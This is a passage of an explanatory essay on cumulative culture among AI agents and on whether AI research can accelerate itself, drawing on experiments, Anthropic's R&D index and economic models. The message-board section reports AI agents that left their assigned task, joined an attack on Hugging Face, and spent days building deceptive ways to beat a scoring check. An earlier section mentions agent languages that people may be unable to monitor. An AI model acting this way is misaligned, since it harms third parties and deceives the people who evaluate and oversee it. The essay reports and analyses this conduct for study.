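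Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection the same year. In each generation, 12 agents received 10 units of wealth each. They met in pairs, and whenever one gave away wealth, the other received twice as much. Everyone would grow rich if everyone gave generously, but each agent gained by keeping its own wealth. Agents could see how their partners had behaved before. After each generation the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

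Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative, although results varied between runs. Those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well, and those based on GPT-4o did worst. The researchers decided that wealth would determine survival, but the agents wrote and revised their own strategies. All three models are now obsolete, so the failure of two of them is poor evidence about current systems.

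Agents have more freedom in experiments from 2026. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that developed their own language and passed it on to others. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but weaker ones could learn it. The bumblebees also learned a trick that none of them could discover, though their trick came from people and the agents' language came from other AI systems. The researchers believe that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, and warn that people may be unable to monitor agents that talk in such a language.

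*TerraLingua* (2026) studies when a simulated population sustains a culture. Its agents could leave artifacts for others to use and extend. They built long series of improvements, and even institutions, when ecological pressure, limits on their cognitive abilities and the shared artifacts reinforced one another. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Capable models thus also needed an environment that made it worthwhile to build on earlier work.

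### The OpenAI message board

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents began to accumulate knowledge, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which many of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

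OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model. The agents posted roughly 6,000 files. On the first evening they mostly asked questions, but later they mainly shared ideas and findings.

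Agents often started from what others had already done. On 9 July, an agent with a large remaining budget found that an earlier agent had the same task. The earlier agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent noted in its reasoning that it could skip a check the earlier one had made. The new agent then set up several research projects and assigned hundreds of pieces of work to other agents.

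The agents also invented conventions. One agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. Others copied the second version, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries. After some agents posted under others' names, a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published signing keys by the end of 13 July. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice.

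Wijk and colleagues think that in many cases the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Cook and colleagues measured this same comparison, whereas here it is a judgement. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

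The agents selected among their own ideas without a person choosing for them, and this worked best when they could check a claim quickly. When one announced a discovery, another often reproduced it before others built on it. For example, some agents thought memory errors were causing their computing environments to restart, but the theory lost support after others reported restarts without memory problems.

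The agents never corrected a more important mistake, which was their belief that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained without solving the tasks. They had found a way to obtain such answers within hours. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on deceptive ways to get past the check they expected.

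An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others how the scoring had gone. Some agents left behind programs to send a report after they had stopped, but the few reports that arrived contained only a little information about the scoring. Knowledge was therefore lost at an agent's death, and the other agents did not see the evidence that would have refuted the false belief.

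The group lost knowledge in larger amounts too. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, but OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the software store. Two days later agents started again from nothing on two separate boards, because the founder of the main one did not know that others had already begun a smaller one. On 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Activity fell sharply, and the group lost whatever those agents had not posted.

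The incident therefore partly meets the test. For a few days, AI systems retained, selected and improved one another's discoveries without people choosing among them. But they worked on a narrow set of problems, and four days is far too short to tell whether the growth would have continued or levelled off. The board spread bad conduct as well as skills. More than 90% of the agents active on it during the attack soon joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

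### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies want AI systems to accumulate knowledge about AI itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by its model Claude. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

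In August, Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. Claude led or collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. About 30,000 agents ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

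The rise is steep, but Anthropic calculated the figures itself from internal messages and documents, and outsiders have questioned its evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in a February report. METR thought the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

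The index measures who does the work, which is different from how much faster the work gets done. Suppose AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/10}\approx 3.6$$

Even if AI did its share instantly, the speedup could not exceed a factor of 5. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached this limit because people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

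People also still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Choosing goals is part of selecting ideas, so Anthropic's agents have passed less of the cultural test than the index might suggest.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

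Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the effect of AI on AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate on its own. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as growth that keeps speeding up even when companies add no more researchers or computing power.

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computation to train a model of given ability. Let $\dot A$ be the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the resulting models. An elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect further discovery in two ways, directly and through more capable AI:

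$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Growth accelerates by itself if $\mathcal{E}$ is greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that making algorithms 1% more efficient directly speeds up discovery by 0.3% and makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. Then $\mathcal{E} = 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, so growth slows down unless companies add people or chips. $\mathcal{E}$ would pass 1 if each 1% of capability sped up discovery by more than 1.4%.

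Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real data by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers about how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it about 4 times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

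The estimate is rough because it relies on what engineers say about their own productivity. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026). They think shortages of data, computing power or time for experiments might stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

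### How far does the comparison with culture go?

The result resembles a population below the threshold in the toy model of culture. Like that population, an AI research system at 9% could look healthy for a long time. In both models, a small change in one number can completely change the long-run outcome.

But the two thresholds separate different kinds of growth. In the toy model, knowledge above the threshold eventually grows by a constant percentage per generation. In Cunningham's model, constant percentage growth happens exactly at the threshold, and growth above it gets faster and faster. If the elasticities stay constant, a tenfold rise in efficiency changes the growth rate as follows:

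| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Half as high |
| 1.0 | The same |
| 1.3 | Twice as high |

A human population could therefore cross the cultural threshold without reaching self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress below Cunningham's threshold can also be very fast. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance on its training task fell by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5-fold each year, while companies kept adding researchers and chips.

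The models also differ in what limits growth. In the toy model, knowledge is lost when people forget or die. AI companies seldom lose a good algorithm, but new ones become harder to find. Cunningham's model also doesn't require AI systems to teach one another. Its threshold could be crossed while people still chose every experiment, if AI made them productive enough.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the *generation time*, the length of one trip around the feedback loop. If each new model takes six months, progress can be faster than exponential but will never become infinite, because only two models arrive each year. If the first model takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many models would arrive within $6+3+1.5+\dots=12$ months. Training runs and experiments can't become infinitely short, so the paper finds such explosions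 harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

### What would a crossing look like in the data?

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest signal of acceleration in AI research, but notes that an unusually large increase in training compute could also cause one. Epoch AI already sees a faster trend in its index from early 2024, before coding agents were common. A bend would therefore be convincing only if progress sped up by more than the added chips and staff could explain.

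Outsiders can't yet make that calculation. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes further measures, such as how researchers spend their time. If AI were close to the threshold, each new model would raise research productivity by a larger percentage than the last. Progress might speed up only on the narrow skills that AI research needs, so economists would also have to look for the effect in other work.

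Populations of AI systems just above and just below the threshold look alike in the early generations, so a graph of total knowledge would do little to distinguish them early on. Researchers would learn more by estimating $r$ and $g$ separately. They could give successive groups of agents a shared library, replace all the agents at intervals, and count how many old findings the newcomers can still use and how many new ones they derive from them. Comparing these agents with others that have the same computing budget but no library would show how much of the progress came from accumulation. A population above the threshold would keep making discoveries after people stopped choosing what went into the library, including in subjects where no program could check the answer.
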